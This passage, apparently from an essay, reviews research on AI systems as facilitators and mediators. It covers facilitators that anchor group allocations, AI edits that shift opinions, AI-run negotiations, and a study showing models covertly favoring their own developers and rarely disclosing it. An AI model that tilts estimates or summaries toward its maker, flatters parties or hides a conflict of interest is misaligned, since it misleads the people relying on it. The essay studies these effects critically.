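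Suppose two members of a group want to give a charity 30% and the third wants to give it nothing, so the average is 20%. The facilitator reports that one member has proposed giving nothing and asks what the others think. If the other two each move a quarter of the way toward that proposal, they give 22.5% and the average falls to 15%. The facilitator could instead report that two members favor 30%. If the third member moves a quarter of the way toward them, the average rises to 22.5%. Both reports are accurate, but the resulting averages differ by 7.5 percentage points.

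A published transcript from a group that Gemini facilitated in the first study suggests how this can happen. Three members with animal pseudonyms were dividing money between two animal charities and housing for orphans. Bear had chosen 40/40/20. Alligator had chosen 50/50/0 but added "I can definitely change". Badger preferred the animals without naming figures. Gemini's next message restated both splits but left out Alligator's willingness to change. Bear then said that 50/50 would be fine too. Gemini proposed 50/50/0, asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a symbolic amount for the orphans, and then asked members to confirm the split. By the time it announced a unanimous decision, less than three minutes into the discussion, it had mentioned that split in five messages in a row.

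Nothing important in Gemini's messages was false. All three members preferred the animals, so they might have reached the same result without its help. But the orphans' charity lost the 20% that Bear had originally wanted to give it, and nobody discussed a compromise such as 45/45/10.

In another transcript, GPT-5 mini made a plain error of the kind that a standard of truthfulness would cover. It kept averaging members' latest proposals and asking whether everyone accepted the result. In its last average, it assumed that a member called Swan wanted 40% for the rainforest charity, although Swan had just written "20 for rainforest". This raised the charity's share of the proposed split from 14% to 21%. Even without such mistakes, averaging rewards exaggeration, because members can pull the result their way by naming more extreme numbers.

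### How far to trust the result

The researchers designed the study to test agreement and call their analysis of steering exploratory. Nine charities and two strategies gave 18 comparisons, so about one would pass the usual 5% test by luck. The Global Fund for Women result is too strong to dismiss as luck, because a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. But the calculation overstated the certainty if it counted the three members of each group as independent, because people who have just talked to each other tend to give similar answers. The comparison also used members' final allocations without subtracting what they had favored before the discussion.

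The explanation is less certain than the shift itself. Anchoring could raise a charity's share as easily as lower it, so anchoring alone does not explain why the Global Fund for Women lost money. Perhaps the outlying proposals for it were mostly low. In one unfacilitated group, a member wanted to give it nothing because its purpose seemed vague, and the group settled on 20%. A facilitator that kept repeating the proposal of zero might have led to a lower figure. Researchers could test this by comparing ordinary facilitators with ones barred from repeating numbers.

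Nobody had told the AI to favor any charity. The closest its instructions came was a sample reply for the summarizing facilitator, which included the words "everyone wants to help people over planet". If that line had any effect, it should have helped a women's charity against the environmental ones.

The experiments also had no human facilitator for comparison, and a person summarizing the discussion might have caused similar shifts. The discussions were short and mostly friendly, and participants had little to lose. Professional negotiators usually arrive with prepared positions, so a repeated number may influence them less. They also have more to lose if it sways them, and they talk for much longer than five minutes.

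### Why satisfaction is a poor test of neutrality

Participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator, especially those who said they cared how the money was divided. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, a reason given in 90 comments from people who preferred the summarizing facilitator and 106 from people who preferred the other facilitator. One wrote that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard".

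But participation was no more equal with a facilitator. The researchers measured inequality by how much the number of messages varied among group members. This measure was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarizing one and 2.14 with the principles one, and the differences are within the margin of error. Members also wrote slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present. In the first study, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per round, while the three people in the group wrote a combined 116. Participants still preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude Haiku, which wrote much less.

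Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but participants' ratings show it less strongly than their comments do. After each round, participants rated how satisfied they were and how heard they felt on a scale from 1 to 5. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without a facilitator. The average for feeling heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. So people did not feel more heard overall with a facilitator, and those who described the facilitators as inclusive were mainly people who liked them.

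Either way, neither the ratings nor the comments showed that the Global Fund for Women was getting less. Each participant saw only a few discussions and could not know what the same group would have decided on its own. Researchers saw the shift only when they compared many groups. The charity also had no representative in the chat who might have complained.

Rivals in a negotiation can complain, but they may not know they have reason to. In the example with packages P, Q and R, developer B could be satisfied with P, which is better for it than no deal, if nobody had told it about R. Training a mediator to please its users is also risky because, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position*, people may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to productive disagreement.

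Ratings can miss improvements too. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had information the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so they could identify the best one only by sharing. Some groups had an AI facilitator that summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for alternatives when agreement came too quickly. It did not know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best. With the facilitator, 57% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 33% without it. Yet members of both kinds of group rated how well their discussion had gone similarly.

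This facilitator also changed what groups decided, but the change was clearly an improvement because this task had a correct answer. *DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, describes telling beneficial influence from harmful influence as a central challenge in studying how AI affects people's views. Dividing money between a women's fund and a rainforest charity has no correct answer, so the obvious baseline is what similar groups decide without a facilitator, though even that baseline does not show which decision was better.

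The hiring experiment also compared a facilitator that wrote to the whole group with one that messaged each member privately. Accuracy was the same, but members preferred the shared facilitator, and some disliked that the private one sent everyone different messages. AI mediators that shuttle between the parties, as Carter did, may have the same drawback, though rivals have stronger reasons to want privacy than strangers choosing a job candidate.

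### Small biases, many messages

A mediator that carries messages between delegations may also reword them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models change the opinions in a text when they edit it, in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine models to write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Other software rated each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). On most topics, the models consistently tilted texts in one direction, for example toward gun control and against atheism.

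To study what happens when many people use such a tool, the researchers adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. In every round, each person's opinion becomes a mixture of the opinion they started with and the opinions they read:

new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average of the neighbors' edited opinions

Suppose the average person starts at 0.4, mildly against something, and the AI moves every message a tenth of the way toward 0.7. The first edit raises the average message by 0.03, to 0.43. Readers then shift slightly toward what they read, and the AI edits their replies too, so the bias builds up. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is balanced, the final shift is the first shift multiplied by (1 − s) / (s + 0.1 × (1 − s)), where s is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original view.

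| Stubbornness (s) | Final average opinion | Final shift compared with the first edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 4.7 times as large |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.9 times as large |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.4 times as large |

In the first row, the average person ends up mildly in favor. The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using biases they had measured in one of the models. The final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times as large as the initial one. These opinions were simulated, and nobody has shown that real opinions move this way.

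The last row is probably the closest to a negotiation, because rivals hold firmly to their positions. If so, the effect of a mediator's wording would mostly fade. The effect might last longer on technical points where the delegations have no settled view, such as how to define a training run. They might exchange hundreds of messages about those points.

Asking a model for its opinion is an unreliable way to find such biases. When the researchers asked models directly about atheism, the models answered favorably, yet the same models tended to slant other people's posts against it.

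An instruction that names no side can also create a bias. On the social network X, the AI model Grok can explain users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the published prompt for this feature on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced this to an instruction to give insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that instruction, they found no statistically significant bias.

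### What large summaries leave out

In the charity experiments, summaries may have given unusual proposals too much weight, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study of 18 models, found a bias against minority views. To examine that bias, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked people whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 points on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1.

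The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. Across all ten of the study's questions, summaries represented these about 0.036 points less well than the rest. For opinions picked at random, the gap was only 0.001. The abstract mentions a risk that the order of opinions also affects the summaries, but the researchers checked this with two models and found no consistent pattern.

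Surprisingly, the people who felt they were in a minority and the people with unusual arguments hardly overlapped. The first group often wrote fairly ordinary things, and the second often did not realize their arguments were unusual. One person argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. The software had searched for unusual tariff opinions separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided, so a person could be on the larger side and still have an argument that summaries tended to neglect.

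The difference from the charity experiments may be due to the size of the group and the kind of content. A summary of three people's views can mention everyone, and a proposal like 50/50/0 is easy to repeat, but a summary of 1,000 arguments can easily omit one. An AI mediator would probably do both kinds of summarizing, so it might repeat one company's extreme opening number at every meeting, yet leave out an engineer's unusual objection when it condenses hundreds of pages of comments.

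### An AI that only asks questions

Not every experiment has found a shift. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI only before the discussion. They assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three to debate one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

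| Preparation | Average opinion change before the discussion | Average opinion change over the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Writing alone | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

These are changes on a seven-point scale, regardless of direction. People who used the chatbot changed their minds earlier, but by the end the totals were almost the same. The three groups did not differ in the direction they moved. The chatbot improved the quality of the debates, as rated by the same AI model that the chatbot ran on. The benefit was mostly in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

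Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer people, which is reasonable for these three policies, though small pushes in opposite directions could have canceled out in the averages. The chatbot had less opportunity to steer than the charity facilitators did. It talked to each person alone, had instructions not to push them toward a view, and told people who asked for facts to look them up. It also never saw the other members' opinions, so it had no proposals to repeat. A mediator could prepare each side for talks in the same way, but once it began carrying offers between them, it would take on the riskier tasks that the chatbot avoided.

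## AI mediators between two parties: a website sale and a refund dispute

Two papers from late 2026 describe experiments in which an AI dealt with both sides of a negotiation. In one, the AI interviewed a buyer and a seller in confidence and then wrote them a new deal. In the other, it joined an angry argument over a refund and suggested ways to settle it. These negotiations are closer to talks between rivals than the charity discussions were, because a better price or a bigger refund for one side comes at the other's expense. But the participants were strangers playing roles online, and they could earn at most an extra $3 for a good deal.

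### Make the deal first, confide afterwards

In 1985 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa suggested that two parties who have just reached an agreement should let a third party try to improve it. He called the result a post-settlement settlement. The third party talks to each of them privately about what they want and proposes a new deal. It takes effect only if both accept it, and otherwise the original agreement stands.

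This order makes it safer to confide in the mediator. Suppose a buyer needs a web domain for a product launch next week. She hides her deadline while they negotiate the price, because a seller who knew about it could hold out for more money. Once they have agreed on a price, the seller can't use the deadline to raise it without her consent. He may have been hiding that he wanted to finish quickly too. If both now tell the mediator, it can propose an immediate sale.

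Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this procedure with an AI as the third party. As evidence that timing matters, they cite an auction experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer would like best. Before the auction, when revealing this could drive the price down, 42% of bidders recommended that location. After the auction, 94% of winners, whose price was already set, recommended it.

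Raiffa's procedure only partly solves Fey and Ramsay's problem. The second stage is also a negotiation, with the first deal as the fallback, and each side can still exaggerate how much a concession would hurt it to get more of the new gains. The argument for candor also works best if the parties never meet again. A buyer's deadline is useless to the seller after the sale, but two AI developers who renegotiated every year would have a lasting reason to hide how little a limit hurt them. Even if a mediator repeats nothing it was told, its draft can reveal a secret. For example, a clause promising transfer within a day suggests that one side is in a hurry.

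### Selling a web domain

Yang and Nyarko, both at Stanford University, recruited 344 American adults online and paired them. One member of each pair played a geography teacher who had bought a domain by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. They bargained in a text chat, where they could make binding offers with a price and any other terms. Everyone received $3 and could earn up to $3 more, depending on how good the agreement was for them. The researchers stressed in the instructions that partners were not competing for this bonus.

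Some pairs simply kept the deal they had made. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person for three minutes. It had the first deal and the transcript of the bargaining but not the confidential instructions for either role, though people could paste in parts of them. It then used both interviews to write a replacement, which each person privately accepted or rejected. Yang and Nyarko call the AI an "information fiduciary", meaning a third party that must not use people's secrets against them. (Whether it could legally owe that duty to two clients at once is a separate question.)

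Both people accepted in 65 of the 75 pairs with complete data, or 87%. In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. The proposed price was the same as before in 73 pairs and lower in two, so almost all the changes were to other terms. Only 12 pairs had included any such terms in their own deals, but all 75 proposals did. These terms usually covered when to pay and close the sale (70 proposals) and who would handle the transfer and its fees (65).

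In all, 319 people rated their final agreements on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Average without the AI | Average with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| It feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| It is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All the differences except the last are too large to attribute to chance, but the new terms may not fully explain them. The control group had no comparable conversation after making their deals. As Yang and Nyarko acknowledge, people who talked to the AI may have liked the attention or responded to the promise of a "win-win" offer. The ratings are also immediate impressions from one invented sale with small stakes, and nobody had to carry out the terms.

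### Did buyers and sellers gain equally?

Each person accepted the new deal, which shows that they liked it at least as much as the old one. If both understood the proposal, it left neither of them worse off, but they may not have shared the gains evenly.

Yang and Nyarko did not report the gains by role. They combined buyers and sellers in the satisfaction results and broke down acceptance only by gender (93% of men and 92% of women accepted). Buyers may have gained much more than sellers, or the reverse, and it is unclear which side refused in the nine split pairs. Every pair had one buyer and one seller, so the researchers could answer both questions from the existing data.

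The unchanged price doesn't prove neutrality either, because the other terms also have value. For example, requiring the seller to do the transfer work helps the buyer, and the seller benefits from a clause requiring public thanks from the buyer.

The interviews influenced which terms the AI considered. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, more often than any other subject, but only 29 of the 105 people whose answers a language model could classify wanted it. Fast payment came up in 52 interviews, and 36 of 51 people wanted it. The AI had instructions to suggest possible terms, so it probably raised recognition itself in many cases. In a three-minute interview, this left less time for things people cared about more. If the AI asked mostly one side about terms they didn't want, the final proposal would reflect that side's interests less well, even though the AI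 had only asked questions.

Another risk of private interviews is that the AI agrees with everyone. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared how an AI and professional human mediators prepared 38 students for a dispute between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups, and the AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately. But 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators'. Afterward, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a person rated them 0.36 points less important.

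The samples are small, but they suggest a mediator could treat both sides identically and still leave both less willing to compromise. In a second experiment, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to be less validating and to question vague answers, which cut the share of affirming messages to 16.8%.

### The first deal limits the damage

Suppose a buyer and seller have agreed on $2,500, the median price in the Stanford experiment. Transferring the domain within a day would be worth $400 to the buyer and cost the seller $100 in trouble, so a fast transfer would leave the two $300 better off in total.

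| Proposal | Buyer's gain over the first deal | Seller's gain over the first deal |
|---|---|---|
| Fast transfer for $2,610 | $290 | $10 |
| Fast transfer for $2,750 | $150 | $150 |
| Fast transfer for $2,890 | $10 | $290 |

Both sides would be better off accepting any of these than refusing, so a biased mediator could choose the first or the last and truthfully point out that both had gained. But it can shift only the new $300 between the two sides, whereas it might have shifted far more if it had written the first draft of the sale. A buyer willing to pay up to $5,000 and a seller willing to take $500 could both accept any price in between, so the mediator could have shifted up to $4,500 from one to the other.

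The same rule also protects any imbalance in the first deal. If the seller got $1,000 for a domain that the buyer would have bought for $5,000, the buyer can veto any correction. The procedure can therefore be neutral relative to the first deal but still leave the gains divided very unequally. Rivals also need a first deal before they can use the procedure. Two AI developers that can't agree on any limit have nothing to improve, though they might begin with a modest agreement, such as sharing safety test results.

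Yang and Nyarko told participants about the AI in advance, which could also have led them to leave useful terms out of their first deals and expect the AI to add them in the second stage. They saw no sign of this. The pairs expecting the AI's help included other terms in 16% of their first deals, compared with 10% of deals in the control group.

### Why earlier software did worse

Gregory Kersten and Sunil Noronha built Inspire, one of the first web-based programs for improving finished deals, and described it in *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* (1997). Before the talks, each person rated the issues, the options within each issue and several complete packages. Inspire turned these ratings into a formula for scoring every possible deal. Once two people had agreed, it checked whether their deal was efficient. If not, it showed both people several efficient packages,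 including some that improved the deal for only one of them and some that improved it for both.

People seldom ended up with a better deal this way. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2016 study by Johannes Gettinger and colleagues, in which 163 pairs using Inspire reached deals that could be improved. Only 52 of them entered the second stage, and 21 improved their deals. Results were similar for a program called Negotiation Assistant, where 14 pairs reached the second stage with an improvable deal, six reopened the talks and three did better. The program as a whole was more useful than its second stage. *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (Rangaswamy and Shell, 1997) reports that 29 of 68 pairs using it reached a deal that exploited their different priorities, compared with 4 of 34 pairs that negotiated face to face or by email.

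The results were poor partly because people's preferences changed as they negotiated, so packages based on their earlier ratings no longer appealed to them. Inspire did not let users revise their ratings at that point, because one person's revision could change which packages were efficient and end the process unexpectedly for the other. People also had to bargain again to get an improvement, and users of Negotiation Assistant found that this revived the uncomfortable part of the talks. After the first deal, GPT-4.1 asked people what they wanted, and they only had to say yes or no to the improvement it proposed.

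However, the 87% acceptance rate can't be fairly compared with the 13% improvement rate. With the older programs, a deal counted as improved only if it raised people's scores. Yang and Nyarko had no such scores and counted how many pairs accepted.

The older design also gave the program less power over the outcome. Inspire let two people see several efficient packages and argue about which to adopt. GPT-4.1 avoided that argument by choosing one package itself, and the parties never saw the alternatives. A mediator could show each side two or three drafts, if the parties were willing to haggle further.

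### Judging mediators by their messages

A dispute is harder to settle than a sale, because each side is usually angry about something the other has done. In an early test of language models on disputes, *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes and had both GPT-4o and human volunteers draft a mediator's reply to each. Evaluators who did not know which reply was which rated the model's as good as or better than the volunteer's in 84% of the disputes, and at least as neutral and impartial in 80% or more.

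The evaluators judged how neutral the messages sounded, and none had experience as a mediator. In one dispute, A wanted B to take down a photograph of A from social media. The human volunteer told B to delete it because keeping it without consent was illegal. The model suggested that B post a picture they both found funny instead, and the evaluator preferred this. The model's suggestion sounds more even-handed, but it leaves out a legal point that, if correct, would have strengthened A's position.

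Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, had 106 people compare mediation messages for recorded disputes, and 71 preferred the model's to a novice's. They also studied 98 live disputes with human mediators and asked GPT-4o afterwards when it would have stepped in. The disputants deadlocked in 11% of cases where the mediator's timing was closer to the model's, and in 29% of cases where it was less close. The link was not quite statistically significant, and it may partly reflect the disputes themselves, because both the mediator and the model would have stayed quiet in a calm one. No model had yet mediated a live dispute.

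### An argument over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) use a language model to mediate a live dispute. A buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one, while the seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they must settle four issues: the refund, the two reviews and whether anyone apologizes.

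The 164 sellers were people recruited online, and GPT-4o played every buyer, partly to create enough disputes that needed a mediator. This seems to have worked, because more than half of the sellers without a mediator failed to settle with the AI, while human pairs deadlock in this scenario about a fifth of the time. Some sellers had no mediator, some had one of 50 novices recruited from the same website, and the rest had an AI mediator instructed to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. A small model, GPT-5 mini, decided after each message whether to step in, and the larger GPT-5 wrote the mediator's messages.

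| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in deadlock | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| Novice human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |

Differences this large would arise by chance about half the time, so the experiment does not show that either kind of mediator prevented deadlock.

The AI did seem to calm the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI stepped in to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly with human mediators, or at the points in unmediated disputes where GPT-5 mini would have stepped in. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately with people's for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness, which also counted toward the negative emotion score.

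### What the joint score rewards

To measure how good a deal was, Hale and Gratch had each seller divide 100 points among the issues according to importance. The AI buyer's points were always the same: 57 for a refund, 16 for the removal of the seller's review, 14 for keeping its own review up and 13 for an apology. Each side's score is

score = sum over the four issues of (points for the issue × how far the side got its way)

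where getting its way counts as 1, failing to counts as 0 and a partial refund counts as one half. Joint points are the two scores added together. Walking away gives both sides 0.

Sellers' points averaged 38.9 for avoiding a refund, 30.3 for removing the buyer's review, 15.7 for keeping their own review up and 15.1 for an apology. The three possible deals below use these averages. In each, both reviews come down and both sides apologize.

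| Refund | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 84.3 | 113.3 |
| Partial | 57.5 | 64.9 | 122.4 |
| Full | 86.0 | 45.4 | 131.4 |

Joint points are highest with a full refund, because the buyer puts more points on the refund than the average seller does. A mediator trying to maximize joint points would therefore side with the buyer on the main issue. The sum rule likewise led to the package that A liked best in the earlier example with P, Q and R. A mediator trying to protect whichever side did worse would suggest a partial refund. The experiment's human mediators had a reason to favor maximizing joint points, since their bonus rose with the share of the possible joint gains that the parties achieved.

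The scoring also treats a deadlock as 0, which is accurate for the experiment, where anyone who walked away lost the bonus. But a real seller who walks away keeps the money and leaves the bad review of the buyer in place, which would be worth 54.6 points to the average seller on the same scale. That seller would do better to refuse the full refund in the table, even though that deal has the highest joint score.

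### Results for each side

Different priorities make it possible for both sides to gain by trading. Hale and Gratch measured this possibility, which they call integrative potential, by comparing the buyer's list of points, b, with the seller's list, s:

integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| × |s|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when both sides divide their points in the same proportions. For the buyer and the average seller, the potential is only about 0.08. It would be 0.64 if the seller put 80 points on removing the buyer's review, 10 on the refund and 5 on each of the other issues. That seller could give a refund in return for the review's removal, and both sides would do well.

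Sellers did better with the AI than with a human mediator as this potential rose, and the effect was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Buyers showed the same tendency, but it was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The result for joint points narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.056). Deadlocks count as 0 points, so the scores could have risen because more disputes ended in a deal, because the deals were better, or both.

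This does not show that the AI favored sellers. The estimated effects for the two sides were fairly close, at 0.39 and 0.27 standard deviations, and Hale and Gratch did not test whether they differed. They also did not report each side's average score under each mediator, so the results do not establish that the AI was neutral either. OpenAI's models played both the buyer and the mediator, and without another company's model in either role, the study cannot show whether this made a difference.

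### A mediator full of suggestions

The AI and the novice human mediators stepped in about equally often, 7.1 and 6.2 times per dispute, but the AI was much more specific. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novices. A typical novice told the parties that both would have to make some compromises. In one dispute, the AI suggested that either the buyer apologize and the seller in return remove the review and give a 20% store credit, or the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and both post neutral updates.

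Hale and Gratch note that this is closer to "evaluative" mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions, than to helping people talk. Evaluative mediation gives the mediator more power over what is proposed. In both of the AI suggestions they print, a buyer who wants a full refund must pay for return shipping. Shipping was not one of the four issues, so it doesn't affect the scores. Unless the buyer had already offered to pay, the AI had settled a small question in the seller's favor.

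The parties could ignore any suggestion, and only they could propose a final deal. But unlike the people in the website sale, they had no first deal to fall back on. If a buyer and an average seller had already agreed on the partial refund in the table, one of them would have vetoed a change to either of the other two deals. Without a first deal, the alternative is a deadlock worth 0, so both sides gain from any of the three deals, and the mediator can influence which one they discuss first.

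The mediators could also see how both sides had divided their points, an advantage they would lack between real rivals. A payment tied to these points gave sellers a reason to state them honestly. But even honest priorities can shift, as users of the older software found. When the sellers restated their preferences after the dispute, the new rankings correlated only moderately with the old ones, at 0.58 on average.

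Hale and Gratch caution that the results may not carry over to disputes between two people, and that such a mediator would need to be compared with professionals before anyone used it when the stakes were high.

### Harder disputes

Sales and refunds may be among the easier cases for an AI. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, tested eight language models as mediators in 40 simulated disputes based on real ones. Another model played the disputants, and the researchers kept only disputes that had deadlocked three times without a mediator. They scored how close the parties were to agreement at the end, from 0 to 1, and calculated how much of the remaining gap the mediator had closed:

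consensus gain = 100 × (score with mediator − score without) / (1 − score without)

The best mediator averaged 34. Across all eight mediators, the average was 41 for disputes over buying and selling and 22 for international disputes. Results were worse when the disputants had instructions to compete. Most of the models were small or open-weight, so today's strongest models might do considerably better.

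Like the agreement score in the charity experiments, this measure ignores who gives way, and Yun and colleagues left procedural fairness for later work.

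## Models that favor their developer or its country

The jersey experiment left open whether an OpenAI mediator would favor a buyer that was also an OpenAI model. The same question would arise if two AI developers negotiated through a model one of them had built, or if China and the United States used a model from either country. Researchers have looked for this favoritism in ordinary questions and tasks, which are simpler than a negotiation.

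### Changing only the name

In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models favor the companies that made them. They use "value leakage" for cases where a model's own values influence its answer in a way the user would not want. The leakage is covert if a user who took the model's words at face value would think the answer was unbiased.

A single answer can't show whether a model favors its developer or its country. If a model puts the chance of a market crash at 25%, nobody knows whether an impartial version of the same model would have given 30%. The researchers therefore asked the same question many times, changed one detail that should not affect the answer, and compared the averages.

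In one test, a user was considering investing in an AI company and asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. A lower probability makes the investment look better. The researchers named each of six companies in turn, used three wordings of the question, and collected 1,000 answers for each combination. In another test, the user shared a tweet by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, that tagged one of the companies. The user then asked how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, by about 2035. A higher probability supports the company's approach.

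| Model | Developer | Lean toward its developer, bubble question | Lean toward its developer, tweet question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 6.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 3.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | About 0 | About 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | −1.2 points | −3.9 points |

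These are averages over the three wordings, and the results sometimes differed between them. Opus 4.7 favored Anthropic by 5 to 8 points in every version of the bubble question, but Opus 4.6 showed almost no lean in one version. The GPT models leaned by up to about a point in either direction depending on the wording, and these differences canceled out in the average. Most of Gemini's lean against Google on the tweet question came from a single casual wording.

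Some of the bubble results have an innocent explanation. A person who mentions investing in Anthropic may want to know how Anthropic would fare, and Betley and colleagues found that models sometimes interpreted the question that way. Gemini, for example, discussed the risk that AI search would reduce Google's advertising income. But this can't explain the tweet results, because the user asked about AGI from any company and the tag was an aside.

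### Choosing and describing the evidence

Another test is closer to what a mediator does. A user had an interesting job at one AI company and an offer from another. The new job came with higher pay and a team to lead, but the work was duller. The user asked only for relevant research papers and a two-sentence summary of each. The researchers had another model score each summary from 0 (an argument for staying) to 100 (an argument for leaving).

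All the Claude models presented the research as more favorable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. The OpenAI models showed no such difference, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

Much of the difference came from which papers the models chose. "Crafting a Job" (2001) argues that employees can reshape their work to make it more meaningful, which suggests that a dull job can improve. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper differently, with an average score of 60 in the first case and 53 in the second. One summary included a warning that there are limits to how far a person can transform an unsuitable role, while another mentioned that a team leader has more freedom to do so. Both are fair points about the paper.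 A mediator that summarized technical studies for two developers could favor one of them in the same way without misreporting any of the studies.

The researchers also had AI agents choose the best of four answers to each question in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two Anthropic and two OpenAI models. An unbiased grader would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.7, chose answers labeled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labeled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's agent, running GPT-5.4, preferred the GPT-4o label on a set of general tasks but treated the two labels equally on the proofs.

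Both agents also preferred labels from stronger models, so they were partly judging by reputation. Betley and colleagues asked the models to rate the labeled models' abilities and found that the ratings did not explain the choices between Opus 3 and GPT-4o. The researchers think loyalty to the developer may be part of the reason. However, an agent running Alibaba's Qwen, which had no company of its own to support, also favored the Anthropic labels. The Claude agent's preference may therefore not come entirely from loyalty to Anthropic.

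The bias disappeared in both agents when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers. A gentler instruction to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment worked for Anthropic's agent but not for OpenAI's. Hiding the names would be harder in a negotiation, because a company's demands usually reveal who it is.

### How often the models disclosed the lean

The researchers checked the final answers and also the reasoning that models write before answering, though for most commercial models they had only the developer's summary of it. They first estimated how many answers the company's name must have changed:

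share of biased answers = (F_own − F_other) / (1 − F_other)

F_own is the fraction of answers that favor the developer when the question names it, and F_other is the same fraction when the question names another company. If these are 70% and 50%, then at least 40% of the answers about the developer were biased, but nobody can tell which ones. The researchers gave each model the benefit of the doubt by assuming that as many of the biased answers as possible were ones that had mentioned or admitted a bias.

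On the bubble question, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but very rarely said that it had affected the estimate. On the tweet question, they mostly did not mention a conflict. In the job test, most models raised a possible bias less than 1% of the time. Fable 5 was the exception, disclosing a possible conflict in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and 6% when the user already worked there. The grading agents never told the user that they had relied on the labels or might be biased.

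Disclosing a conflict of interest is better than staying silent, but the reader still has to guess how much to adjust the mediator's number. A negotiator who already knew that Anthropic had built the mediator would learn nothing from the disclosure.

### Can a tilted estimate be truthful?

Neither outcome makes a forecast of 25% false. Testers can check a long record of forecasts, because events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. But small biases are hard to find this way. If the true chances are around 30%, testers would need the outcomes of about 190 independent forecasts to distinguish a gap of 6.5 percentage points from luck. They can find the same bias without waiting for outcomes by changing the company's name and comparing the forecasts.

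So a biased estimate can pass the narrow standard of truthfulness that Evans and colleagues described in 2021, but it fails the broad one because it misleads the user. If the model also says its estimate is unbiased, it fails the narrow standard too, because that is a false claim about how it reached the number.

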